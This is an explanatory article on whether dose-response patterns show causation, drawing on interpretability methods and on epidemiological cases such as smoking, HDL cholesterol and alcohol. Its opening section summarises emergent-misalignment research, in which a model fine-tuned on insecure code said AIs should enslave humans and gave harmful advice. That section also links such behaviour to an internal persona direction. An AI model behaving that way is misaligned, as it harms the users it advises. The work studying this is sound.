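# Dose-response patterns in model internals as evidence of a causal mechanism

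## Training data, internal features and behaviour: three causal claims

In research on language models, a dose-response pattern is a steady change in a measurement as the amount or share of some kind of training data increases. For example, researchers train several copies of a model on increasing shares of toxic text or bad advice, and find that some signal inside the models grows with the share. The term comes from medicine, where the dose is an amount of a drug or an exposure. Since Austin Bradford Hill's list of 1965, epidemiologists have counted a graded response among the signs that an exposure causes a disease.

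Explaining a dose-response curve by saying that the training data produced the signal and the signal causes the model's behaviour combines several causal claims. The curve can be excellent evidence for some of them and no evidence for another, so they need separate terms.

### What researchers measure and change inside a model

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, the last of which gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define what each layer does and stay the same across prompts. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce for a particular prompt. At a given layer and position in the text, they form a vector h, often with thousands of entries, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

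A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations represent, such as that a text is in French or that a request is dangerous. A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space. If v is a vector of length one in that direction and h is the activation vector, the projection v·h (each entry of v times the matching entry of h, added up) measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this linear picture as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

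Their own definition of a feature also requires the structure to be causally relevant to the concept it goes with. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term more loosely, for any subspace of the model's representation, and leave its meaning to further tests. The looser usage is better for asking whether features drive behaviour, because the stricter one settles that question by definition.

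Researchers commonly find features in one of two ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, on labelled examples. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that needs no labels and learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE latent, a unit that has its own direction and is inactive on most text. Researchers usually work out what a latent represents by looking at the passages that activate it most. Both methods read activations without changing them. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on information that later layers never use. A probe can also pick up a correlate of the concept, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

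Steering and ablation change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Steering replaces an activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength; a negative α subtracts the direction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steer with SAE latents in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to every token's activations at one layer. Ablation removes a direction or a component from the computation. For a single direction v of length one, it replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which has zero projection onto v.

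Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, built from thin matrices with far fewer numbers to learn.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with example answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code. When asked about other things, it also said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave harmful or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears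 after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. It differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests, because the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.

One candidate explanation involves a persona direction, which is a direction in activation space associated with answering as a particular kind of character, in this case a malicious one. This explanation is a useful example because it is easy to believe.

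### Five models, three arrows

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher fine-tunes five copies of one model on the same 4,000 questions about car maintenance. The share of answers that give bad advice is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on the copy, and all other training settings are the same. She then asks each fine-tuned copy the same set of questions unrelated to cars. She measures the average projection of its activations on a persona direction, which is the same for all five copies, and the share of its answers that a grader marks as malicious.

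| Share of bad advice (D) | Average projection on the persona direction (F) | Malicious answers (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 9% |
| 75% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 100% | 2.4 | 24% |

Write D for the dose, F for the strength of the feature and B for the behaviour. Someone looking at this table might want to assert any of three things:

- D → F: the data changes the feature. Train on more bad advice and the projection goes up.
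- D → B: the data changes the behaviour. Train on more bad advice and the model gives more malicious answers.
- F → B: the feature changes the behaviour. Raise the projection, by whatever means, and the model gives more malicious answers.

A diagram of the three claims has D on the left, F in the middle and B on the right. One arrow runs from D to F, another runs from F to B, and a third curves around F from D to B. The curved arrow stands for all the changes the bad advice makes to the weights that affect the answers without acting through this feature.

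The claim that the training data changes the behaviour (B) concerns the total effect, so it can be true because the data acts through the internal feature (F), through other routes, or both. F is a mediator if the data affects B through it, and a by-product if the data changes F but F has no effect on B. A mediator need not carry the whole effect. Statisticians call the part that does not pass through it the natural direct effect. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains that when this part is small, the mediator can be interpreted as capturing most of the total effect.

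Interpretability researchers already use this kind of diagram, usually with a different first cause. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied the method to gender bias in language models, treats the input text as the common cause of everything in the network. In a dose-response study, the first cause is the training data, which shaped the weights before the model received any prompt. Testing either arrow from D therefore requires training several models, while one trained model is enough to test the arrow from F to B.

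### Seeing a value and setting it

The three claims are about what happens when something changes, while the table records what the experimenter observed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two. P(B | F = f) is the probability of the behaviour among models observed to have the feature at strength f. P(B | do(F = f)) is the probability of the behaviour when somebody sets the feature to f and lets the rest of the computation run as before.

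A fuel gauge shows that a measurement can rise with the dose and predict the outcome without causing it. As the fuel in a car's tank increases from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 litres, the needle rises at each step, and so does the distance the car can travel. The needle's position predicts that distance very well, but pushing the needle up with a finger doesn't make the car go any further.

Joshi and colleagues work through the same contrast for refusal, a model's habit of declining certain requests. If activations h at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, so that P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal), then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may encode a confounder, some other concept that affects both h and the refusal and so makes them move together. Correlation alone does not distinguish this case from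 one in which h causes the refusal.

If researchers replace h with a chosen value and the rate of refusal changes, they know that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This does not establish that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak. Pearl's next level, the counterfactual, concerns single cases, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Evidence from one level does not by itself support claims at the next.

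### Why assigning the dose settles two claims and leaves the third

In the example the experimenter assigned the dose. She chose the five percentages, and nothing about the copies could have influenced which one got which, since they were identical until training began. For the dose, then, seeing and setting coincide:

P(F | D = d) = P(F | do(D = d)), and likewise P(B | D = d) = P(B | do(D = d)).

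The feature cannot have affected the dose, because the dose came first. The remaining alternative explanation is chance, since two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models if, for example, the examples come in a different order. Researchers can account for this variation by repeating the runs. They are in a stronger position than doctors usually are in a medical trial, because a model can be copied exactly. Doctors have to randomise because no two patients are alike.

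However, attributing these effects to bad advice depends on the condition "with all else held fixed". If the bad answers are also shorter or ruder than the good ones, the experimenter has varied these properties together, and her conclusions apply to the combination. Each bad answer in her datasets also replaces a good one, so she cannot tell from the table whether the effects come from more bad advice or less good advice. These problems make it uncertain what exactly D is, but *something* about the datasets still changed both the feature and the behaviour.

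The third claim differs from the other two because nobody set F. The experimenter observed a projection of 2.4 in a model she had trained only on bad advice. The last two columns of the table rise together, and her choice of dose is enough to explain why, since D affects both F and B and is therefore a confounder. Assigning the doses more carefully does not help, because reducing noise will make F and B line up more closely whether or not F affects B.

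Two explanations of the five copies fit every number in the table. In the first, the bad advice strengthens the persona direction, and later layers use that direction to produce an answer, so a stronger projection causes a nastier reply. In the second, the bad advice strengthens the same direction but separately changes other weights that produce the nasty replies, and nothing downstream uses the direction. The fuel gauge example already illustrates this ambiguity, and a short piece of algebra shows how general it is.

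Statisticians sometimes estimate the effect of a variable that nobody set by using one that somebody did set, a method called instrumental variables. Here, the assigned dose would be used to estimate the feature's effect on the behaviour. The method requires that the dose affect the behaviour only through the feature, so the curved arrow in the diagram must be absent. But whether that arrow is absent is a large part of what the experimenter wants to know.

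If F had stayed flat in the table while B rose, the persona direction, as measured here, could not have carried the effect of the data. F did not stay flat, but the same would be true if the feature were only a by-product of training. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing F directly, for example by ablating the persona direction in the copy trained entirely on bad advice. If the feature carries the whole effect, the rate of malicious answers will fall from 24 per cent towards zero. If it is a by-product, the rate will stay at 24 per cent. A fall to 15 per cent would suggest that the feature carries part of the effect and that the rest bypasses it.

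### Doses that nobody assigned

Many studies use an observed dose, which researchers measure in data collected for other reasons, rather than an assigned one. Suppose the five models in the table came from five companies, and a researcher estimated the share of bad advice in each company's training data. A company that collected more text from web forums would have more bad advice in its data, but also more slang and quarrelling. It might also have built a smaller model or spent less on safety training. Any of these could affect the persona direction, so P(F | D = d) need not equal P(F | do(D = d)). The feature still cannot have caused the dose, since the data came before the model. But the claim that the data changes the feature, which was secure when the experimenter chose the percentages, is now open to doubt, and so is the claim that the data changes the behaviour.

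The same difficulty arises inside a single model. A researcher can count how often each of a thousand words occurs in the training text and test whether the model represents the frequent ones more clearly. The dose is each word's frequency, but frequent words also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, they tend to be shorter and to appear in more kinds of text. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of the differences that the researcher has measured.

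Barez and colleagues write that controlled manipulation of training data would give the strongest evidence about how the data shapes a model's abilities, but that researchers seldom attempt it at realistic scale because it is expensive. Fine-tuning five copies of a model costs much less than pretraining a large one five times from scratch. Researchers can therefore assign doses most easily in fine-tuning experiments and in small models, while for the pretraining of the largest models they often have only observed counts.

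## The biological gradient in epidemiology

Epidemiologists can seldom assign a dose. They cannot order people to smoke for thirty years, so they compare people who already smoke different amounts and ask whether smoking explains the difference in disease. They came to treat a graded response as a sign of causation while working with mostly observed doses, and most objections to that inference also come from observational research.

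### Hill's argument

Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, an address to doctors concerned with illness at work, asked when an association justifies a verdict of causation. He listed nine aspects of an association to examine and called them viewpoints. The fifth is the biological gradient, another name for a dose-response curve. His example was lung cancer, for which he gave these death rates among doctors:

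| Cigarettes per day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors per year | Ratio to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

Hill thought that this steady rise added "a very great deal" to the evidence that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died of it more often than heavy smokers, the case against cigarettes would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost. A causal explanation would then have required a much more complicated relationship between smoking and cancer, whereas a clear gradient "admits of a simple explanation".

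Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints, including the biological gradient, gives indisputable evidence for or against causation, and that none "can be required as a sine qua non". They help us judge whether any other explanation of the facts is as likely as cause and effect, or more likely.

### What a rival explanation has to match

Simplicity is a fairly weak reason to trust a gradient. Hill gave a better one when discussing another of his viewpoints, the strength of the association. He argued that anyone who blames something other than cigarettes needs a feature of life closely linked to both smoking and the amount smoked, and that such a feature should be easy to detect.

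Some algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose cigarettes are harmless and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. If a share p of the smokers at some dose have the factor, and a share q of the non-smokers, then the death rate at that dose, divided by the rate in non-smokers, is

[1 + p(R − 1)] / [1 + q(R − 1)].

This ratio can never exceed R, so a factor that multiplies the risk by less than 32 cannot produce the last row of the table. If R = 40 and no non-smoker has the factor, then 18 per cent of the lightest smokers, 49 per cent of the middle group and 79 per cent of the heaviest smokers must have it to reproduce Hill's ratios. Explaining the gradient therefore takes more than a higher overall rate of the factor among smokers, which would be enough to explain a simple difference between smokers and non-smokers. The factor must also become more common as the number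 of cigarettes rises, and by roughly the right amount at each step.

Much of a gradient's strength as evidence comes from its steepness. Hill noted that smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Another factor that doubles or triples the risk could produce a gradient that shallow, and Hill found it much easier to think of such factors in this case, such as diet or lack of exercise.

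### Gradients without causation, and causes without gradients

A confounder can produce a dose-response pattern if both the exposure and the risk of disease increase with it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of Down syndrome, which becomes more common with birth rank. Birth rank has no effect on the condition, but later children have older mothers on average, and the risk rises progressively with the mother's age.

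Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give a deliberately simplified example. Drinking may weaken the immune system and so lead to active tuberculosis. Overcrowded housing may also cause both heavier drinking and tuberculosis. If overcrowding increases step by step with alcohol consumption, so will tuberculosis, even if drinking has no effect on it. They conclude that a dose-response relationship is weaker evidence of causation than most people think, because confounding can easily produce one.

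Confounding can produce a dose-response gradient, and Murad, Verbeek and colleagues (2023), in *GRADE guidance 38*, expect the necessary conditions to be common. A confounder is a cause of the disease, so disease risk will usually change with its level, and it is by definition associated with the exposure. Their example is coffee and pancreatic cancer. One early study reported relative risks of 1.0, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.2 for people who drank no coffee, one or two cups a day, three or four, and five or more. Later studies, which followed people over time, found no causal effect. Murad and colleagues attribute the gradient to smoking, since smokers drink more coffee and smoking raises the risk of this cancer.

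Smoking alone cannot explain the gradient, though. By the figures that Murad and colleagues quote, even 40 cigarettes a day multiplies the risk of pancreatic cancer by only about 2.1, which is too small an effect for confounding by smoking to produce a ratio of 3.2. Critics of the original study suspected its comparison group, which included many hospital patients with digestive complaints that may have led them to cut down on coffee. The gradient was still spurious, but a mixture of biases is harder to spot than a single confounder.

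Real causes can also fail to show a gradient. Rothman and Greenland cite DES, a synthetic oestrogen that causes a rare vaginal cancer. Its effect shows a single jump instead of a steady rise with dose, perhaps because every dose doctors prescribed was large enough to have the full effect. For these reasons, Rothman and Greenland call a monotone association neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. A curve that changes direction refutes only causal hypotheses that predict a monotone curve.

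Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, raises a different objection. He defines an effect counterfactually, as the difference between what happens to a person at one exposure level and what would have happened to the same person at another. A curve with k dose levels then contains k − 1 separate effects, so Hill's four groups of doctors give three. Each comparison may have its own biases and need its own correction. For instance, light smokers might differ from non-smokers mainly in income, while heavy smokers might differ from light smokers mainly in how much they drink. One bad correction can bend or straighten the curve, so adding dose levels gives the researcher more chances to misjudge the overall pattern.

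Hill already conceded most of this, since he never required a gradient or thought it decisive. But a gradient can be strong evidence against a particular rival explanation that predicts a different shape. Rothman and Greenland give the example of women who took replacement oestrogen and had more cancer of the womb lining. Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who found cancers that were already there. Bleeding tends to start soon after treatment does, so on this theory short-term users should have had the highest risk, whereas if oestrogen caused the cancer, risk should have tended to rise with longer use. In fact, long-term and short-term users showed the same association. This was not the rise that the causal theory predicted, but it ruled out early detection as the explanation for all but a small fraction of the cases.

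As another check, Shimonovich and colleagues suggest looking for an outcome that the confounder can cause but the exposure cannot. In a study of alcohol and tuberculosis, that outcome could be head lice, which spread through overcrowding but not through drinking. If heavier drinkers still have more lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment was incomplete, and the gradient with tuberculosis is suspect as well.

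### When a gradient makes hidden bias a worse explanation

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum turned this dispute into a question that researchers can answer from a given dataset. His method compares pairs of people, one exposed and one not, who match on everything the researcher has measured. Hidden bias means that some unmeasured difference made one of them more likely to be the exposed one. The number Γ (gamma) is the most by which this difference can multiply a person's odds of exposure. With Γ = 1, both people in a pair were equally likely to be the exposed one. If the exposure has no effect, then apart from chance the exposed person will be the sicker of the two in at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of the pairs.

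Suppose that in a very large study the exposed person is the sicker one in 75 per cent of heavy-dose pairs and 60 per cent of light-dose pairs. To explain the first figure without a causal effect, a sceptic needs to assume a hidden bias of 3, since odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 75 per cent. The second figure needs a bias of only 1.5. A sceptic who may assume that hidden bias grows with the dose can therefore explain the whole gradient, and including the light-dose pairs doesn't make this any harder. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of pair makes it easier, because the combined figure of 67.5 per cent requires a bias of only about 2.1. But if there is good reason to think the bias was the same size at both doses, no single value can explain both figures, and the gradient is strong evidence of a causal effect.

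In *Does a dose-response relationship reduce sensitivity to hidden bias?*, Rosenbaum (2003) concluded that it may or may not, and that a suitable analysis of the data can show which. In *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, Rosenbaum (2004) then proposed a measure of how much strategies of this kind help to distinguish causal effects from hidden biases. Design sensitivity is roughly the amount of hidden bias that a study could withstand if the effect were real and the sample very large. In the example, design sensitivity is 3 for the heavy-dose pairs alone.

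### How GRADE uses gradients

GRADE, the most widely used system for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence, has four levels, from very low to high. Randomised trials start at high and other studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results, or raise it for a few favourable signs. A dose-response gradient is one of these signs and raises the rating by one level. The traditional reason was that a gradient makes confounding a less likely explanation, a claim that Shimonovich and colleagues dispute.

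Murad and colleagues accept the criticism in their revised guidance. They write that a gradient "does not make confounding less likely" and advise reviewers to establish that the gradient is credible before giving it any weight. Reviewers should check the statistical analysis, the likelihood of confounding, whether the trend appears within studies as well as between them, whether different studies agree on it, and whether other evidence, such as a known biological mechanism, supports it. The statistical analysis and the likelihood of confounding matter most. A gradient based on two doses is clearly less credible than one based on more, since fitting even a straight line with an error term takes at least three points. Reviewers should not raise the certainty rating for red meat and heart disease, despite a gradient, because people who eat a lot of red meat differ in many other dietary habits.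 Even a credible gradient raises certainty by one level at most, because there may be confounding that nobody has thought of.

If reviewers must first rule out confounding by other means, it is not obvious what the gradient adds. Murad and colleagues answer that it increases certainty that there is some effect, and certainty about the size of the effect at doses between those studied. It gives no reason to think that the effect is large. This position is sensible but much more modest than that of Hill, who treated the gradient itself as an argument against rival causes.

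### HDL cholesterol: a graded marker that drugs could raise

HDL cholesterol is a closer parallel to a feature inside a model than the exposure in Hill's example, because it is a quantity inside the body rather than something people did. It is the cholesterol that high-density lipoproteins carry in the blood, and for decades doctors called it "good cholesterol" because people with more of it had less heart disease.

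The gradient between HDL cholesterol and coronary heart disease was large and well documented. *Major Lipids, Apolipoproteins, and Risk of Vascular Disease* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2009) pooled data on about 300,000 people from 68 studies. Each year, 6.4 in every 1,000 people in the lowest third for HDL cholesterol developed coronary heart disease, compared with 2.4 in the highest third. After adjustment for other risk factors, including other blood fats, each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol was still associated with a 22 per cent lower risk.

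Geneticists then tested the causal claim by Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene, roughly at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL cholesterol should not differ systematically from others in diet, income or smoking. The method is a form of instrumental variable analysis, so it assumes that the variant affects the disease only through HDL cholesterol.

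In 2012, Voight, Peloso and colleagues published *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, a study of a genetic variant that raises HDL cholesterol but has little effect on other known risk factors. The observational gradient predicted that carriers, with their higher HDL cholesterol, would have 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. Their odds were almost the same as non-carriers' (odds ratio 0.99). The researchers also combined 14 variants that affect HDL cholesterol into a score. Per standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol, the observational odds ratio was 0.62 and the genetic one was 0.93, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 1.26. This interval allows for a modest benefit, but not one as large as the observational data implied. The method could detect an effect, since a similar score for LDL cholesterol predicted a doubling of the odds.

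Drug trials gave similar results. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007), Barter, Caulfield and colleagues reported on a trial with 15,067 patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 per cent. Patients who took it had 25 per cent more major cardiovascular events than the control group, and their death rate was 58 per cent higher. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a marker and worsens the outcome. But the drug also raised blood pressure, so the trial could not show whether raising HDL cholesterol had no benefit or had a benefit that a separate harm outweighed.

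Dalcetrapib gave a cleaner test, because it had little effect on LDL cholesterol. *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues, 2012) reported that HDL cholesterol rose by 31 to 40 per cent in patients on the drug and by 4 to 11 per cent in those on placebo. The rate of cardiovascular events was 8.3 per cent on the drug and 8.0 per cent on placebo, a difference well within chance. A third drug of the same family, anacetrapib, reduced coronary events by 9 per cent in a 2017 trial with 30,449 patients. It doubled HDL cholesterol, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 18 per cent, which is enough to account for a benefit of that size.

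Heart disease was steadily less common in people with higher HDL cholesterol, but raising HDL cholesterol did not produce the benefit expected from this gradient. Some researchers still think that HDL particles protect arteries in ways that the amount of cholesterol in them does not reflect, and they may be right.

### Alcohol: a curve that lost its dip

Moderate drinkers have lower death rates than non-drinkers, and heavy drinkers have the highest rates, so the curve relating alcohol consumption to mortality looks like a J. Rothman and Greenland wrote in 2005 that researchers disagreed about which parts of the J reflected the effects of alcohol and which came from confounding or other biases. Some non-drinkers, for example, have given up alcohol because they are ill.

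*Association of Habitual Alcohol Intake With Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* (Biddinger, Emdin and colleagues, 2022) examined data on 371,463 people in Britain. Light and moderate drinkers smoked less than abstainers, exercised more and ate more vegetables. Adjusting for such confounders weakened the apparent protection from moderate drinking.

Two gene variants that are common in East Asia make drinking unpleasant and sharply reduce how much people drink. Millwood, Walters and colleagues used them in their 2019 paper *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, which drew on a study of about 500,000 adults in China. When they sorted men by reported drinking, they found the familiar dip in risk, with fewer strokes and heart attacks among those who drank about 100 grams of alcohol a week than among non-drinkers or heavier drinkers. When they sorted men by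 the average intake predicted from their genes and region, which ranged from 4 to 256 grams a week, the dip in strokes disappeared. For each additional 280 grams a week of predicted intake, or about four drinks a day, the risk of stroke from a blocked artery rose by 27 per cent and the risk of stroke from bleeding in the brain by 58 per cent. Predicted intake had no clear relationship with heart attacks.

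The study could also check the assumption that the variants act only through drinking, because Chinese women carry the same variants but few of them drink. Among women, the variants were not associated with a higher risk of stroke. If the variants harmed blood vessels by some other route, they should have raised women's risk too. One limitation is that each genetic group mixes abstainers with heavy drinkers, so averaging could hide a small drop in risk among light drinkers. Even so, the rise in stroke risk with heavier drinking remained after the change of method, while the apparent protection from light drinking disappeared. Höfler's analysis allows for this difference because it treats each step between doses as a separate effect with its own biases.

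### What carries over to trained models

An experimenter who assigns the share of bad advice in a fine-tuning set avoids the confounding that arose with birth rank and coffee, and Höfler recommends randomised trials for dose-response questions for much the same reason. Hill valued the gradient as an argument against confounders, and GRADE raises ratings for gradients only in non-randomised studies. But when the experimenter assigns the dose, two doses with enough repeated runs can already show that the data has an effect. Intermediate doses then mainly show the shape of the curve, and each one needs enough runs of its own.

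The thousands of patients in a medical trial differ from one another, so the trial provides evidence about people in general. Twenty fine-tuning runs on copies of one model are more like twenty experiments on the same patient. They can measure the effect in that model precisely, but they do not show whether another model would respond the same way.

Assigning a dose also does not establish what the dose consists of, because more of one thing in a training set of fixed size means less of another, as in a diet. When researchers measure a dose without assigning it, as they do with word frequencies in existing text, the epidemiologists' objections apply in full.

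The HDL case applies even to the best-controlled experiment. A persona direction that strengthens with each increase in bad advice is like HDL cholesterol before the drug trials, an internal quantity that tracks the outcome but that nobody has directly manipulated. Assigned training data cannot simply be treated like the gene variants, because it may affect behaviour by routes that bypass the feature. Unlike cardiologists, who needed a drug to change HDL cholesterol, researchers who work on models can add or remove a single direction in the activations. They still have to check what else the change does, since torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol as intended but also raised blood pressure.

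## Why a cause and a by-product give the same curve

Two equations capture the ambiguity between a mediator and a by-product. With D for the dose, F for the strength of a feature and B for the behaviour, suppose that

F = aD + u

B = cD + bF + e

Here a is how much one unit of dose raises the feature, b is how much one unit of the feature raises the behaviour, and c is how much one unit of dose raises the behaviour without acting through the feature. The noise terms u and e average zero and represent differences between training runs that received the same dose.

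### Two worlds with one curve

Let D count the quarters of a training set that consist of bad advice, from 0 to 4, and let B be a score for malice. In a mediator world, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, so the data strengthens the feature and the feature does all the work. In a by-product world, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2. The data strengthens the feature just as much, but it changes the behaviour by another route. Putting the equation for F into the equation for B gives

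B = (c + ab)D + bu + e

The noise averages out, so the average of B is (c + ab)D, which is 2D in both worlds.

| Dose (D) | Average F, both worlds | Average B, both worlds | Average B with F set to 0, mediator world | Average B with F set to 0, by-product world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

F and B also correlate across models in both worlds, but in the by-product world this is only because both follow the dose. The two worlds give different results when we set F to 0, which means discarding the equation for F and keeping the equation for B. The malice then disappears in the mediator world and stays at 2D in the by-product world.

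Infinitely many other values of b and c also fit. The curves fix a at 1 and c + ab at 2, which leaves one equation, b + c = 2, for two unknowns. With b = 1 and c = 1, the feature carries half the effect. With b = 5 and c = −3, it carries more than the whole effect, and the other routes offset the excess. Adding doses, or runs at each dose, will measure the total effect more precisely but will never supply a second equation. A flat curve is just as ambiguous. If b = 2 and c = −2, the behaviour doesn't change with the dose, even though the feature strongly affects it.

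A distinctive curve shape doesn't help much either. If the feature follows a bent curve, F = g(D), then B = 2F in the mediator world and B = 2g(D) in the by-product world have the same bend. The by-product explanation does require the feature and the behavior to bend in the same way separately, but a single change during training could easily produce both bends.

### What adjusting for the dose can recover

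An observer could notice one difference between the two worlds. In the mediator world, but not in the by-product world, a run with an unusually strong feature for its dose will also tend to behave worse than other runs at that dose. A regression of B on both D and F tests for this pattern, so it estimates b entirely from the scatter of F around its dose-response line.

If the line is tidy, there is hardly any scatter to use. Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, give the variance of the estimate of b, which in the notation here is

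Var(e) / (n × Var(u))

where n is the number of models. If r is the correlation between D and F, then Var(u) is the total variance of F multiplied by 1 − r². The variance of the estimate is therefore 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be for an equally variable feature that had nothing to do with the dose. Statisticians call this multiplier the variance inflation factor.

Suppose a researcher trains 20 models, four at each of the five doses, and the noise in B has a standard deviation of 1.

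| Correlation of dose and feature (r) | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of the estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 3.5 |

She wants to know whether b is 2 or 0. At a correlation of 0.95 she can probably tell, since the two values are about four standard errors apart. At 0.99 they are less than two standard errors apart, and at 0.999 the regression is useless for telling them apart. A cleaner trend is therefore stronger evidence that the data changes the feature, but it makes it harder to learn what the feature does.

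In *Power of Product Tests of Mediation as a Function of Mediator Collinearity*, Beasley (2012) worked out how the correlation between treatment and mediator affects standard tests of mediation. In one example with 200 cases, the mediator has a weak effect on the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator. The chance of detecting the mediation peaks at about 27 per cent, when the correlation is 0.2. Above a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls towards 5 per cent, which is the test's false-positive rate. If the mediator's effect is stronger, the peak comes at a higher correlation, but when the treatment predicts the mediator perfectly, the tests can never detect a separate effect of the mediator.

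A high inflation factor does not by itself make a result unreliable. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, objects to dismissing any regression in which the factor exceeds 4 or 10. In his hypothetical example, an analysis with a factor of 20 gives a firmer result than one with a factor of 1.25, because it has four times as many cases and leaves much less of the outcome unexplained. By the same reasoning, the researcher with a correlation of 0.99 could match the precision available at 0.95 by training about 106 models instead of 20. That is feasible for LoRA runs on a small model, but hardly for pretraining a large one.

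More runs do not solve a second problem, which is that nobody assigned the scatter either. Suppose the feature is a pure by-product, so b = 0, but some runs absorb the bad advice more thoroughly than others. Call this difference U, and let

F = D + U

B = 2D + 2U + e

Then B equals 2F + e in every run. The regression will return b = 2 and c = 0, which is correct in the mediator world but wrong here, because setting F to 0 would leave B at 2D + 2U. A thousand runs would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. Loeys and colleagues make the same point about psychology experiments. Even when researchers randomise the treatment, an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome can create an apparent effect where there is none, and they cannot detect this from the observed data.

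### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that divides a total effect into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that does not. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define the parts without assuming straight lines. Write F(d) for the strength that the feature takes after training at dose d, and B(d, f) for the behaviour of a model trained at dose d whose feature somebody sets to f. For a change in dose from 0 to 4:

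- total effect = B(4, F(4)) − B(0, F(0))
- indirect effect = B(4, F(4)) − B(4, F(0))
- direct effect = B(4, F(0)) − B(0, F(0))

The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect, which is 8 in both worlds. That effect is entirely indirect in the mediator world and entirely direct in the by-product world.

Both parts contain B(4, F(0)), the behaviour of a model trained entirely on bad advice but whose feature is only as strong as it would be after training on none. No ordinary training run produces such a model, because training at dose 4 gives the feature the strength F(4). To estimate B(4, F(0)) from a standard experiment, researchers have to assume that, among models trained at the same dose, no confounder affects both the feature's strength and the behaviour.

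Assigning the dose does not guarantee that this assumption holds. It makes the group trained at dose 4 comparable with the group trained at dose 0, but the assumption concerns differences within each group. Researchers can measure and adjust for a known confounder that existed before the treatment. However, Imai and colleagues point out that the usual analysis cannot adjust for a confounder that the treatment itself changes, even when researchers have measured it. Almost any plausible confounder in a fine-tuning experiment, such as a second feature that the bad advice also strengthens, will be of this kind because the copies were identical before training.

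How much can a randomised treatment establish if researchers make no such assumption? Imai and colleagues calculated the full range of indirect effects compatible with the data when mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables. The range always includes zero. They illustrate this with an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay on news stories about immigration. A negative story with a picture of a Latino man raised the share of anxious readers from 33 to 60 per cent, and the share who wanted less immigration from 64 to 82 per cent. It is natural to conclude that the story worked by making people anxious. But in a simulated population that could have produced these figures, the possible indirect effect of the story ran from −0.18 to 0.83, so the data did not even settle whether anxiety raised opposition or lowered it. (The true value in the simulation was 0.30.)

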